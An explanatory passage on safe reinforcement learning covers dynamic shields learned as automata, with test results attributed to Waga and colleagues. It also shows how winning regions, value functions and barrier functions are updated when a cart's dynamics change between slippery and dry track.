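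The dynamic shield treats moves it has never seen as safe, because otherwise the agent could not explore. It starts with too few possible disturbances and adds more as failures reveal them, so it would not stop a cart from driving into the wall the first time. Robust methods, which follow the more usual order of learning under uncertainty, start with too many possible disturbances and remove some, so the safe set is safe from the beginning and grows.

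Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned automaton correctly describes everything the real system can do. To learn such an automaton, the agent must try all available actions in long enough episodes, and the system must respond deterministically once the agent's and the environment's moves are fixed.

Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each combination of task and method. It reduced the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour in all seven, by about 77% on a car-racing task compared with unshielded training. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the reduction was only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623 episodes, and the final controller was safe in 73% of test episodes instead of 80%. The researchers suggest that the shield probably blocked some useful exploration there. The method added at most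 about two and a half hours of computing time.

### Updating each certificate

When a model changes, a game solver can start from scratch or from the old winning region. The next table shows the position limits for the finite cart at speeds 1, 2 and 3 when the solver reuses the old region.

| Round | Slippery track dries | Dry track becomes slippery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 7, 4 | 9.5, 8, 5.5 |
| 1 | 9.5, 7.5, 4.5 | 9, 7.5, 5 |
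| 2 | 9.5, 8, 5 | 9, 7, 4.5 |
| 3 | 9.5, 8, 5.5 | 9, 7, 4 |

When the track dries, every intermediate region is safe, so the filter can use each one immediately. However, the solver may miss a newly safe area from which the system cannot reach the old region, and only recomputing from scratch is sure to find it. When the track becomes slippery, the old region contains the whole new one, so the solver always finds the new region exactly, but until it finishes, it marks some losing states as safe.

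A value function behaves in the same way, and an engineer can start the solver from the old function. With three state variables, a graphics card can recompute the function from scratch so quickly that the old one isn't needed, but a good starting point matters more in larger systems.

Adapting a barrier function can be as simple as changing a number. With pushes of up to 0.2, full braking changes the hand-made barrier (10 − p)/3 − v at a rate of at least 0.8 − v/3. This lower bound is non-negative for speeds up to 2.4, so lowering the speed limit from 3 to 2.4 makes the barrier valid again. The engineer has to repeat this check for each new model, and a complicated machine may not allow such a simple adjustment.

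If the new safe set is smaller, the system may already be outside it when the update arrives. A cart at p = 8 and v = 2, on the edge of the old maximal safe set, is no longer guaranteed to stop before the wall. A cart at p = 1 and v = 3, on the edge of the old hand-made barrier's set, exceeds the new speed limit but can still stop by about p = 6.6.
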